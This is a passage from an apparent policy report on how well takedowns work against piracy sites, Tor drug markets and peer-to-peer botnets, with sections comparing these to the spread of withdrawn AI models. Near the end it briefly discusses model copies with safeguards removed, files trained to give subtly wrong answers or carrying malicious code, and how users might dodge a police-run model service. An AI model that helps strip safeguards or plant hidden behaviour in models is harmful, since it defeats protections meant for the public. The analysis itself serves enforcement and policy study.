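| Danaher and colleagues | British blocks, 2012–2014 | Three months per round | University programme that receives gifts from the film studios' trade association |
| Aguiar and colleagues | kino.to, 2011 | About six months | One researcher worked for the European Commission; Portuguese public science grant |
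| Danaher and Smith | Megaupload, digital sales | 18 weeks | Same university programme; sales data from three studios |
| Peukert and colleagues | Megaupload, cinema revenue | About seven months | National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation |
| Quintais and Poort | Review and consumer survey | Not applicable | Google |

The results do not always favor the funders. Researchers with film-industry support reported that the Pirate Bay block failed to increase legal viewing, and the Google-funded review acknowledged that the larger British blocks had worked. The short observation periods are a bigger problem than the funding. No study in the table followed users for even a year, and in most of them a block would look successful even if pirates found a good replacement after six months.

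### The Pirate Bay in 2014 and KickassTorrents in 2016

On December 9, 2014, Swedish police raided a data centre in Nacka, outside Stockholm, and The Pirate Bay went offline. After the 2006 raid it had come back within three days, but this time it took more than seven weeks, until January 31, 2015.

Within days of the raid, the people behind another torrent site, isoHunt, put up a searchable copy of The Pirate Bay's listings and then published software that let anyone set up a similar copy. The tracking firm Excipio counted roughly 100 million internet addresses sharing files by BitTorrent around that time. The number fell to about 95 million the day after the raid and was back at 100 million by December 12. Downloads already under way didn't depend on the website, so a count over a few days could miss a slower decline in new ones. Even so, file sharing showed no sign of a collapse, although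 the most famous piracy site was offline for weeks.

Many of its users went to KickassTorrents, which had been growing for years and became the most visited torrent site. American prosecutors later estimated that it had 50 million visitors a month. Its operator was not publicly known, and the site had changed domain names several times to escape seizures and blocks.

Investigators found the operator of KickassTorrents through ordinary business records. According to the American criminal complaint, the same internet address was used on the same day to log in to the site's Facebook page and to make a purchase from Apple's iTunes. Apple's records linked the purchase to an account belonging to Artem Vaulin, a Ukrainian. An undercover tax agent also bought an advertisement on the site, and its representative gave the agent details of a Latvian bank account for the payment. Polish police arrested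 Vaulin in July 2016, and American authorities seized the site's domain names.

KickassTorrents did not recover as The Pirate Bay had. Some of its former staff opened a similar site that December, but it never became as popular. The Pirate Bay again became the most visited torrent site. Torrentz, a popular search engine for torrents, closed voluntarily about two weeks after the arrest, and ExtraTorrent, another large index, did so in May 2017. Neither operator gave a full explanation, so we can only guess whether the arrest influenced them. The rankings show where many users went, but they don't measure how many stopped using torrent sites.

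The site made money for years, but in collecting it the operator left records that helped the investigators. A person who puts a file online for free and has no further involvement leaves far fewer such records.

### Advertisers, search engines and internet providers

A joint report by the music and advertising industries in 2012 found that more than two thirds of infringing sites got most of their income from advertising. Kino.to earned an estimated €150,000 a month from it. Rights holders therefore asked advertisers and card companies to stop dealing with pirate sites, a method that payment firms later applied to sites hosting AI models. In 2017 an advertising-industry group announced that these efforts had halved pirate sites' advertising revenue. The group was judging its own campaign, and the drop in revenue doesn't show how much downloading fell.

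Quintais and Poort cite research by Lauinger and colleagues, who concluded that cyberlockers were probably the most vulnerable to a loss of income, because storage and bandwidth are expensive. An index is cheap to run, and its operator may not be motivated by profit. Pressure on payments therefore works best against the services that store and deliver the files.

Search engines could also make pirated copies harder to find. In research summarised by Danaher and colleagues, Reimers studied a company that found pirated e-books, had websites take them down and had search engines remove the links. Sales of the affected titles rose by 15%. In an experiment, Sivan and colleagues moved pirate links further down people's search results, and those people watched more films legally. This is strong evidence that search order matters, because the researchers decided who saw which results. But the people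 affected were searching for a film, and moving links down would do little about someone who already had a favourite pirate site.

Internet providers can go further than blocking sites and disconnect a customer entirely. American music companies tried to force them to do this by suing one provider, Cox Communications, in 2018. The companies had sent Cox repeated notices about customers who shared music illegally, and Cox had kept many of these customers connected. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The jury had also found Cox liable for profiting from infringement it could have stopped, but the appeals court rejected this finding because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded. The court also ordered a new trial on damages (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability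 in Copyright Law*).

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company contributes to its users' infringement only if it intends the infringement. To prove intent, a plaintiff must show that the company either encouraged people to infringe, as Grokster had, or offered a service tailored to infringement, without substantial lawful uses. Cox had not promoted piracy, and internet access clearly has lawful uses, so knowing that particular customers would keep infringing did not make Cox liable.

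After the ruling, internet providers face little risk from copyright suits over what their customers do. A provider could still be liable if it promoted piracy. It could also be liable if it profited directly from infringement it had the power to stop, because the Supreme Court did not review that kind of liability. Since 1998, American law has protected online companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers and, for companies that store users' files, removing material after a complaint. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, argued that internet providers now have little reason to meet these conditions because they hardly need the protection (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

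The ruling concerns only copyright, and Congress could change the law. But its effects extend well beyond internet providers. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold online platforms and AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement.

European courts, by contrast, can order an internet provider to help stop an infringement even if the provider has done nothing wrong and owes no damages. Cox would therefore probably have won on liability in many European courts too, but still have had to block the sites.

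### Live sport and mistaken blocks

Football leagues have pushed blocking much further than film studios did. A film stays valuable for years, but an illegal stream of a match keeps its value for only about two hours. Its operators can also move it to a new address in minutes, so a court order that takes weeks comes too late to stop it.

Italy's Piracy Shield system began operating in February 2024. Rights holders enter the addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, without a judge reviewing each address first. In October 2024 the system blocked part of Google Drive, and many Italians lost access to their files for several hours.

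Such mistakes are especially likely when a provider blocks a numerical address instead of a site's name. Companies such as Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and speeds them up, put thousands of unrelated sites behind the same few addresses, so blocking one address can cut off many of them. This has become routine in Spain, where providers have blocked shared Cloudflare addresses during football matches since February 2025 under a Barcelona court order obtained by the league. Shops, software tools and personal websites have become unreachable on match days. Cloudflare and a Spanish security association asked the court to cancel the order, but it refused in March 2025.

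Courts and regulators have also targeted services that people use to get around blocks. In May 2025 a Paris court ordered five VPN companies to block about 200 sports-streaming domains. In January 2026 Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing to block sites in its public domain-name look-up service, which people can use instead of their internet provider's. Cloudflare said it would fight the fine.

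These regimes fit the British studies' finding that a block does more when it closes more of the alternatives at once. But they also show that a chokepoint is valuable to innocent users for the same reason it is valuable to the authorities. If Cloudflare cooperates, a government can order it to drop one named customer without affecting the others. A government that can't get that cooperation is tempted to order providers to block Cloudflare's addresses instead, which affects everyone who shares them.

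### Whether legal streaming did more

Quintais and Poort argue that piracy declined mainly because people got affordable, convenient legal services, and much less because of enforcement. They surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries and compared the countries' copyright laws. Google, which funded the work, had an interest in this conclusion because it receives vast numbers of demands to remove pirate links.

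Their best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where music piracy fell between 2008 and 2012 while film and television piracy almost doubled. During those years, Spotify gave Dutch listeners a cheap and easy legal service, but nothing as good existed yet for films. The same pirate sites offered both music and films, so stricter enforcement can't easily explain why one kind of piracy fell and the other rose.

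Evidence from Sweden supports the same conclusion. In April 2009, Sweden made it easier to identify and sue file sharers. Internet traffic dropped by 18% and music sales rose, but most of the effect had disappeared after six months. In a survey the following year that allowed several answers, 56% of people who were downloading less music than before gave Spotify as a reason, and 34% gave the new law. People may be more willing to say they found a better service than to admit they feared being sued, so the real gap could be smaller.

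It is disputed whether piracy has declined, and by how much. The tracking company MUSO reported a 1.6% increase worldwide in 2017, mostly because of television and music, though critics have questioned its figures. Recorded-music revenue, which is easier to measure, fell from $25.2 billion in 1999 to $14.6 billion in 2014, then rose to $17.3 billion in 2017, when streaming brought in 38% of the total. The recovery began more than a decade after the courts closed Napster, but soon after paid streaming became popular.

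Legal services explain the long-term trend better than blocking and seizures do. The gains from blocking and seizures were mostly below 10%, and nobody has shown that they lasted. But the British blocks worked partly because legal services existed. The blocks made piracy more troublesome when Netflix had made legal viewing easy. Without a legal option, viewers might have kept looking for another pirate site. This may also be why the closure of kino.to in 2011 produced no overall increase in legal viewing, since Germans could not yet buy an unlimited subscription to a service like Netflix.

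A legal service also seems better at keeping people away from piracy than at winning them back. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from the iTunes store, and piracy of those programmes rose by 11.4%. NBC returned them to the store the following September, but piracy did not fall significantly.

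## Police operations against markets on Tor, 2013 to 2026

### What Tor hides and what it leaves exposed

When an online drug market closes, most of its customers have no legal shop to turn to, whereas users of a closed pirate film site can subscribe to Netflix. The markets are also harder to locate than pirate sites because they run as onion services, websites that people can reach only through Tor, a free network of several thousand volunteer-run computers called relays. Normally a browser connects directly to a website's server, and each receives the other's numerical address. On Tor, the visitor and the server each send their traffic through a separate chain of relays. Each relay has the addresses of only the machines just before and after it, so no single relay can link the visitor to the server.

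The two chains meet in four steps:

1. The server picks a few relays as contact points and connects to each through a chain. It posts a signed list of them in a directory spread over many relays, much like BitTorrent's DHT.
2. A visitor enters the site's onion address, a string of 56 characters computed from the server's cryptographic key. Tor uses it to look up the contact points.
3. The visitor's browser chooses another relay as a meeting place and tells the server about it through one of the contact points.
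4. The server builds a chain to the meeting place, and the two exchange data there.

No registrar issues onion addresses, so none can cancel them. An internet provider sees only encrypted traffic going to the first relay, so it can block Tor as a whole but not a single market. The blocking orders that courts used against film sites therefore don't work against individual markets. Nobody can complain to a market's hosting company without first finding out which company it is.

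Tor hides only the connection. The server is still in a data centre, and police who find it can seize or copy it. The people who run a market write emails, pay bills and make mistakes, all of which can help police identify them. Bitcoin payments stay on a public ledger permanently, so investigators can follow the money years later to an exchange that has its customers' names on record, unless traders have obscured the trail with a mixer, which blends many people's coins. Drugs sent by post also need a delivery address.

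Sellers also depend on their reputations. A buyer can't sue a seller who sends nothing, so buyers rely on ratings from earlier customers. Most markets also hold each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery. This protects buyers from sellers but not from the market's operators, who can shut the site and keep everything in escrow, a theft known as an exit scam. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) reports that the administrator of Sheep Marketplace disappeared in 2013 with $100 million. Of the 24 closures in the study, 12 were exit scams, nine were police raids and three were voluntary.

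When a market closes, its sellers lose their ratings. They can keep some of their reputation with a cryptographic key, usually made with the program PGP. Only the key's owner can sign messages with it, so a seller who moves to another market can prove to old customers that the new account belongs to the same person. Using the same key on both markets also helps investigators connect the accounts.

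### Silk Road and Operation Onymous, 2013 and 2014

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first large drug market on Tor. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* reports that it handled more than $300,000 in transactions a day. Investigators bought drugs on the site and infiltrated it, partly through the accounts of cooperating users. In October 2013, FBI agents arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, while he was logged in to the site. They seized the site and about 174,000 bitcoin. A court sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

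Former staff opened Silk Road 2.0 about five weeks after the arrest. Its staff included an undercover American agent. In November 2014, police forces from 17 countries closed the site in Operation Onymous, together with Cloud 9 and other sites. They made 17 arrests and seized about $1 million in bitcoin. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the operation had taken more than 400 onion addresses offline, but many of these led to the same sites. Agora and Evolution, two of the largest markets, stayed open.

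Trade on the remaining markets grew. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites measurements by Soska and Christin showing that total sales were higher after each Silk Road closure than before it. The sociologist Ladegaard linked the increase to news coverage, which also seems to have led some Germans to piracy after the kino.to raid. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that Onymous sharply reduced transactions and registrations of new sellers, but both returned to similar levels within a few months.

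These markets were a tiny part of the drug trade. *Platform Criminalism* (2017) cites an estimate of $150–180 million for their combined turnover in 2015, against a United Nations estimate of $321 billion for the world's retail drug sales a decade earlier. Even closing every market permanently would have removed less than 0.1% of retail sales, and some buyers would have gone back to street dealers.

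ElBahrawy and colleagues tested how general this recovery was, using Bitcoin transactions on 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. After a closure, total trading volume across all markets dropped, then recovered in nine days on average and within three days in half of the cases. Five days after a market closed, 85% of the expected number of returning users were trading on another one. About two thirds of the users who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the highest trading volume.

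The people who moved also traded the most, with the median user who moved having sent and received $3,883 in total, ten times as much as the median user who did not. A closure therefore got rid of occasional customers and left most of the trade intact. The study's data don't cover people who switched to Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom, and its method of identifying users by grouping Bitcoin addresses is imperfect. But those errors would have to be very large for the recovery to have taken several months rather than nine days.

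Police action may have made it easier for sellers and buyers to move between markets later. Ouellet and colleagues describe work by Ladegaard, who found that markets widely adopted systems for verifying sellers' identities after a major disruption. The number of directories listing active markets also grew. Sellers could then take their reputations to a new market, and buyers could find them there.

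### Operation Bayonet, 2017

By 2017 the police knew that users moved to other markets when one closed, and they planned for it. Dutch police had received a tip about a server belonging to Hansa, a medium-sized market. In *Crypto-market enforcement*, Afilipoaie and Shortis (2018) trace the tip to Bitdefender, a private security company. German police arrested Hansa's two administrators, who told them where the other servers were. On June 20, Dutch police took control of the market without its users noticing.

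The police kept the market running. They linked its main server, in Lithuania, to one in the Netherlands, where they made a live copy of the database. They also used the site's source code to switch off the feature that encrypted users' private messages, so buyers who relied on it sent their home addresses in a form the police could read.

On July 5, American agencies closed AlphaBay, the largest market, and police in Thailand arrested its administrator, Alexandre Cazes, a 25-year-old Canadian. The FBI estimated that the site had more than 200,000 customers, 40,000 sellers and 350,000 listings, and had handled over $1 billion since 2014. The agencies did not announce the closure, so many users assumed that Cazes had run off with their money. As they looked for a new market, registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. The police then suspended registrations for a while, as other markets had done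 when a rival's users flooded in, and nobody became suspicious.

Cazes died in a Thai prison cell on July 12, apparently by suicide. Forum users learned of the arrest and death the next day but still didn't connect AlphaBay's closure with Hansa. On July 20, the police closed Hansa and announced that they had been running it for 27 days. They had monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

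An obvious drawback of the operation was that the police let some 27,000 transactions go ahead, many of them for drugs. Two days before the operation ended, Hansa banned the sale of fentanyl, an opioid that kills in very small doses. Most of these buyers would probably have found the same drugs on another market. That argument is weaker for the users who joined after AlphaBay closed, because the police could have closed Hansa too and left them with one fewer market to use.

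### What Bayonet did to trade and to trust

After AlphaBay and Hansa closed, sales recovered about as fast as after earlier closures. Dittus (2017), in *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, published weekly sales estimates from data that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had begun collecting a few weeks earlier for another purpose. Total sales fell when AlphaBay closed. Hansa's sales more than doubled the following week, and when Hansa closed too, people moved to other markets. Total sales returned to their previous level less than a month after AlphaBay closed. The European Union's drugs agency also reported no visible effect on total revenue.

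The Oxford team estimated sales from buyers' reviews, which often appear days or weeks late, so the weekly figures are rough. The published chart also ends in July, less than two weeks after the police revealed that they had run Hansa. The chart is good evidence that closing two markets didn't stop the trade, but it covers too short a time to show what effect the deception had.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for that effect in sellers' behaviour. Every day since 2014, they had copied the user list of the forum at Dream Market, which became the leading market after the operation. Dream usually gained about 20 users a day, but from July it gained more than 60, and on some days 180. The researchers then used Grams, a search engine for drug markets, to check whether the usernames or PGP keys of all 220 sellers who registered in July and August had appeared elsewhere.

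About half had come from AlphaBay alone, 8% had used both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2% had come from Hansa alone. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but only 50% fits its chart and its count of 131 sellers with a known past.) Searches on Grams found no history for the remaining 40%. Two thirds of the 131 with a known past kept both their name and their key.

The timing suggests that Hansa's exposure frightened people more than AlphaBay's disappearance did. Sellers from AlphaBay arrived on Dream Market in large numbers right after July 5 and kept their identities. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier analysis by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, found that no sellers registered on July 22 and 23. After that, sellers almost stopped arriving from Hansa, while the number of sellers with no history kept rising. The researchers think many of these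 were experienced sellers who had dropped their old identities because the police might have linked those to their real names.

Sellers who lose their market but stay in business suffer a real but fairly short financial loss. When a leading drug market disappeared without warning and its sellers had to start elsewhere with no ratings, their prices fell by up to 9% on average, and both ratings and prices took about three months to recover.

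The Dream study can't establish how many sellers had to start over under new identities. Some of the 40% with no known history may have been true beginners, and the researchers don't report what share of Dream's new sellers lacked a history in an ordinary month. Hansa was also a small market, so few of its sellers would have moved to Dream in any case. The study counts only people who joined Dream, which leaves out everyone who gave up selling. The 131 sellers with a known history are a tiny fraction of the 40,000 on AlphaBay.

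Buyers and sellers also discussed the operation openly on Reddit. Bradley and Stringhini read thousands of comments from two forums there for *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*. In the week after AlphaBay vanished, over 60% of the people who described the consequences complained of lost money. Once people knew the police were involved, that share fell to 13%, and many more worried about what the police knew about them.

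Before the police announcement, only nine of 132 comments about future plans (about 7%) mentioned quitting or taking a break. Afterwards, about 85% of those who stated a plan said they would carry on, which suggests that the share who wouldn't had roughly doubled. Some of those carrying on had become more careful and would make only small purchases directly from sellers they already trusted. Choosing a new market had also become harder, because Hansa, the forums' favourite replacement for AlphaBay, had turned out to be a police trap, and people reasoned that the next favourite might be one too.

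Reddit comments are weak evidence of behaviour, since anyone could post and people who quit had little reason to announce it. A comparison with the earlier Operation Hyperion is more useful. In autumn 2016, police in several countries wrote to or visited suspected buyers and sellers to warn them. Swedish police alone said they had spoken to 3,000 people. Users on the same forums largely treated the operation as a joke and took it as a sign that the police couldn't make arrests. The warnings seem to have frightened people much less than proof that they had been dealing with the police for a month.

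The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from Bitcoin records. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) sorted sellers by whether they worked on one market, on several, or directly with buyers outside the markets. All three groups shrank after Bayonet, and all recovered except the sellers active on several markets. These sellers had connected the markets, and they had the most to lose if the police were watching one market. But some may still have been active on several markets, because a seller who used a separate Bitcoin wallet for each market, or switched to Monero, would no longer be counted in this group. Direct trade between users was also already larger than trade on the markets, so a buyer who lost faith in markets could keep buying without them.

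### From DarkMarket to Operation TorNado, 2021 to 2026

In later seizures, police went back to the simpler method of closing a site and arresting whoever ran it. On January 11, 2021, European police seized the servers of DarkMarket, then one of the largest markets, and arrested its alleged operator. To study how sellers choose a new market after a closure, Ouellet and colleagues tracked 979 seller names across 17 markets that traded in stolen data, such as credit card numbers and forged documents, in the month before the seizure and the month after.

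If many sellers had moved from one market to another in one month, more were likely to follow in the next. The researchers had expected this tendency to strengthen after the seizure because frightened sellers would look to their peers for guidance, but it didn't. The number of routes between markets rose from 95 to 122 out of a possible 272, so the markets became more connected. The researchers contacted 360 sellers and got only one complete interview and one partial one, but the answers were consistent with the data. One seller said "i have plenty of backup storefronts already active" and was not worried about closures.

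This result may differ from the finding that selling on several markets stayed rare after Bayonet because the two studies cover different goods and years, and a seller of stolen card numbers doesn't have to post a parcel. If sellers move between markets as predictably as Ouellet and colleagues found, police could repeat the Hansa operation by taking over the market sellers are most likely to move to before closing the one they use now.

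The closure of Hydra had the biggest effect on trade, and it involved no deception. Hydra was a Russian-language market with about 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 sellers. Its couriers hid drugs in parks and stairwells for buyers to collect, instead of posting them. On April 5, 2022, German police seized its servers and 543 bitcoin worth about €23 million. They arrested nobody that day, but American prosecutors charged a Russian accused of running the servers, and in December 2024 a Russian court sentenced the market's organiser to life in prison. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that daily revenue on all markets fell from $4.2 million before the closure to $447,000 immediately after, and that revenue for 2022 was about half the previous year's.

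Hydra had received the large majority of all the money spent on such markets, so when it closed, its users had no other big Russian market to move to. AlphaBay's users, by contrast, could move to Hansa and Dream. Several new Russian markets then competed for Hydra's customers, and total revenue began growing again in 2023. The case suggests that a market's share of the trade matters more than how police close it, and that a dominant service is worth closing before a strong rival appears.

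In June 2025, police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users and servers in the Netherlands. Officers arrested the suspected administrator, a German, in Barcelona. They also arrested a moderator and six leading sellers. Particle.news' *Operation Deep Sentinel Seizes Archetyp Market, Arrests Administrator* puts the seized assets at €7.8 million and the site's total trade at over €250 million. A Europol official told The Record, a security news site, that the operation cut off "a major supply line" for dangerous drugs. Many users moved to a rival called Abacus, which went offline about a month later, apparently in an exit scam.

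By then police were making more use of the records they had seized. In Operation RapTor, announced in May 2025, they arrested 270 people, according to The Record. The US Department of Justice credited leads from the servers of four markets that had already closed. Operation TorNado continued this work until October 2026. Police in 14 countries targeted people who had traded on Archetyp, the same four older markets, forums and messaging services. They made 354 arrests and seized 5.7 tonnes of drugs, 209 firearms and more than $234 million, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). The FBI said it had traced two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a seller in North Carolina.

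Even if everyone arrested in TorNado had used Archetyp, they would have been fewer than one in 1,600 of its users. The risk for a large seller was certainly higher, because police concentrate on sellers, but that risk does not necessarily reduce total trade. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) cites Europol's 2026 threat assessment, which describes criminals moving quickly to new platforms when a market closes, and markets splitting into sites that each specialise in one kind of crime.

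### Trust in a market and trust in a model file

Bayonet damaged trust for longer than it reduced sales, at least among sellers who worked on several markets. But nobody has shown that the loss of trust reduced the amount of drugs people bought. The booter takedowns that Vu and colleagues studied also affected customers' sense of safety more than the number of attacks. Seized records have stayed useful for longer, with investigators still using data from closed markets two years later, and arrests remove particular sellers.

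Someone who wants a copy of a withdrawn AI model needs much less trust in the supplier than a drug buyer does. Hosting sites commonly list a hash for each model file, and people who downloaded the original can compute it again from their own copies. If a stranger later offers a file with the same hash, it is the same file. The uploader therefore needs no ratings and can use a new name every time, so police would achieve nothing by destroying the uploader's reputation.

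Users have to trust other people again when the file has been modified. Many people who want a model for harmful purposes look for a version with the safeguards removed. A hash can confirm that two people have the same modified version, but not that the version is any good. Users can identify a useless file within minutes by checking whether it answers their questions. They are much less likely to notice that someone has trained it to give subtly wrong answers on certain subjects, or that a file in one of the older formats carries malicious code that runs when they open it. They therefore depend on well-known uploaders and recommendations, and fakes or arrests could damage that trust.

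The closest equivalent to Hansa would be a website that runs a model for its customers.

| What the user relies on | Drug market | Downloaded model | Model on a stranger's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is what it claims to be | Seller's ratings | Hash for an original, tests for a modified version | Tests, though the operator can switch models at any time |
| The money is safe | Escrow | Usually nothing to pay | The operator could keep a prepaid balance |
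| Nobody is collecting evidence | The user can't check | The download may leave a record, but later use need not | The operator can save every request and answer |

Police who secretly took over such a site could read customers' requests and trace their payments. They would face the same objection as the Dutch police, since they would have to keep answering harmful requests or risk giving themselves away. If the operation became public, the most frightened customers would have a good reason to stop renting and, if they had suitable hardware, run the model on their own machines, where police would have no service to take over and no log to read.

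## Dismantling peer-to-peer botnets, 2013 to 2026

Police have sometimes stopped or deleted programs on private computers without seizing or even visiting them. They did this to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers running malicious software (malware) that takes orders from criminals, usually without the owners' knowledge. The criminals use the machines to steal banking passwords, send spam, flood websites with traffic or install more malware for paying customers. No other kind of takedown has come as close to recalling copies already on other people's machines.

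### Why operators gave up central servers

In the simplest botnet, every infected machine regularly contacts a command server to fetch instructions and deliver stolen data. If the server goes offline, the malware stays on the machines but receives no more instructions. In 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed command servers for several spam botnets. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a review of takedown research, cites a study by Clayton that found a significant drop in spam at a British internet provider around that time.

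*SoK*, a 2013 paper by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, observed that central servers made botnets easy targets. Some operators looked for a design without them. Zeus, a family of password-stealing programs that appeared in 2007, at first relied on command servers, which security researchers learned to track and block routinely. A peer-to-peer version, which became known as GameOver Zeus, followed in September 2011. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, by Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, says it was apparently designed to withstand this blocking. By 2013, Rossow and colleagues had counted eleven active peer-to-peer botnets, some with more than a million machines.

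These botnets work somewhat like BitTorrent without a tracker. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and exchanges lists with them. In GameOver Zeus, some machines also served as relays, and the rest fetched commands from them and sent them stolen data, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016). As a fallback, the malware generated 1,000 new domain names a week and looked for instructions there. The operator could regain contact by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to cover all of them, about 52,000 a year.

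The design got rid of the single server, but each machine had to trust address lists from unknown machines. Defenders can pose as an infected machine and map the network by asking other machines for their lists. They can then send out false addresses, which either leave machines with no peers to contact or direct them to a server the defenders run, called a sinkhole.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

By 2014, GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, a quarter of them in the United States. The FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. On May 30, police from 12 countries and a group of security companies began Operation Tovar, which redirected the infected machines to substitute servers.

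CrowdStrike, a security company that helped carry out the takeover, explains in *GameOver* (2014) that the legal basis included a temporary restraining order, which is an emergency order from a civil court. Together with criminal court orders, that order let the FBI redirect the machines' requests and record their internet addresses, so that internet providers could warn the owners. The FBI did not look at the contents of anyone's computer.

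About six weeks later, the Justice Department reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that all or nearly all of the active machines were out of the criminals' control. The number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%. Counting copies would have understated Tovar's success, because the remaining copies could no longer take orders from the people who wrote them.

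American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but he was not arrested. In July 2014, security researchers found a new version of the malware that had dropped the peer-to-peer links and used only generated domain names. It had to infect machines from scratch because the previously infected ones were still contacting the substitute servers.

### Emotet and Qakbot, 2021 to 2025

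With Emotet, the police went on to delete the malware. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and grew into a service that broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, not on peer-to-peer links. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers, according to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a statement from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors.

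Computers infected with Emotet were already programmed to fetch updates from its servers. Police replaced the Emotet file on those servers with their own, and the computers downloaded it at their next update. The new file cut them off from Emotet's operators. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reported about 1.6 million infected computers over the previous nine and a half months, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

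On April 25, a command from German police uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. by each computer's own clock, SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* estimated that the command reached roughly a million computers.

Researchers saw Emotet again on November 15, almost ten months after the seizure and less than seven after the mass deletion. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines it had already infected. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when security companies removed 94% of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security firm Check Point, found more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in the 11 months that followed.

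The police file did not remove other malware, and Emotet's operators had often installed TrickBot for customers. So some of the computers used to bring Emotet back may have been ones that police had cleaned of it in April. But the new botnet was small at first, and its operators had to rebuild it with new servers.

The FBI used a similar method in August 2023 against Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into companies' networks. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The FBI gained access to Qakbot's servers, redirected its traffic through the FBI's own servers and told the infected computers to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and lists seven participating countries. The authorities also seized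 $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

Microsoft reported a small new Qakbot email campaign that December. The Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* describes an indictment alleging that the group's leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, also found ways to work without a botnet. As recently as January 2025, the group allegedly flooded companies with spam and tricked employees into giving it access. Deleting the malware removed the group's most convenient way in, but Gallyamov allegedly still had partners who could turn any access into ransom money.

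### PlugX and the reach of a warrant

Hackers working for the Chinese government used a version of the spying tool PlugX that could spread on USB drives. In 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that the infected machines still contacted. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reported that 2.5 million different addresses in more than 170 countries contacted Sekoia's address over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. A criminal could have bought control of the machines just as cheaply, which was an argument for cleaning them.

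PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could technically clean infected machines worldwide. But it had no clear legal right to change other people's computers, and it left the decision to each country, as Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in remote deletion, and ten went through with it. The campaign sent the command to 5,539 internet addresses.

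In the United States, the FBI first tested the command to make sure it affected nothing else on a computer. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it used nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. One court could cover the whole country because, since December 2016, federal rules have let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in many districts. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reported that the FBI did not warn the owners beforehand, in case the hackers made changes in response. It notified them afterwards through their internet providers.

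Even if the American figure and the 5,539 addresses don't overlap, they total about 9,800, roughly a tenth of the addresses that contacted Sekoia on a typical day. The comparison is rough because many computers can share one address and a single computer can use several. Some countries may also have used the data to warn owners instead of sending the command. Still, the same command would have worked in all of these countries, so the limit was mainly legal and political. A command also couldn't reach USB drives that weren't plugged in.

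Deleting software from a computer without its owner's consent risks damaging the computer. If a faulty command damaged one computer in a thousand, an operation as large as the one against Emotet would damage about a thousand. The American operations against Emotet and Qakbot therefore dealt only with what the botnets' operators had installed. They didn't touch the owners' files or remove other malware.

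### Sality and Operation Endgame, 2026

Sality began in 2003 as a virus and later became a peer-to-peer botnet. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike fed false entries into the contact lists that held the network together, while authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized domains that the machines could have used to fetch new malware. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that this isolated more than 15,000 machines. The malware will stay on them until their owners remove it, and the operator remains unidentified and free.

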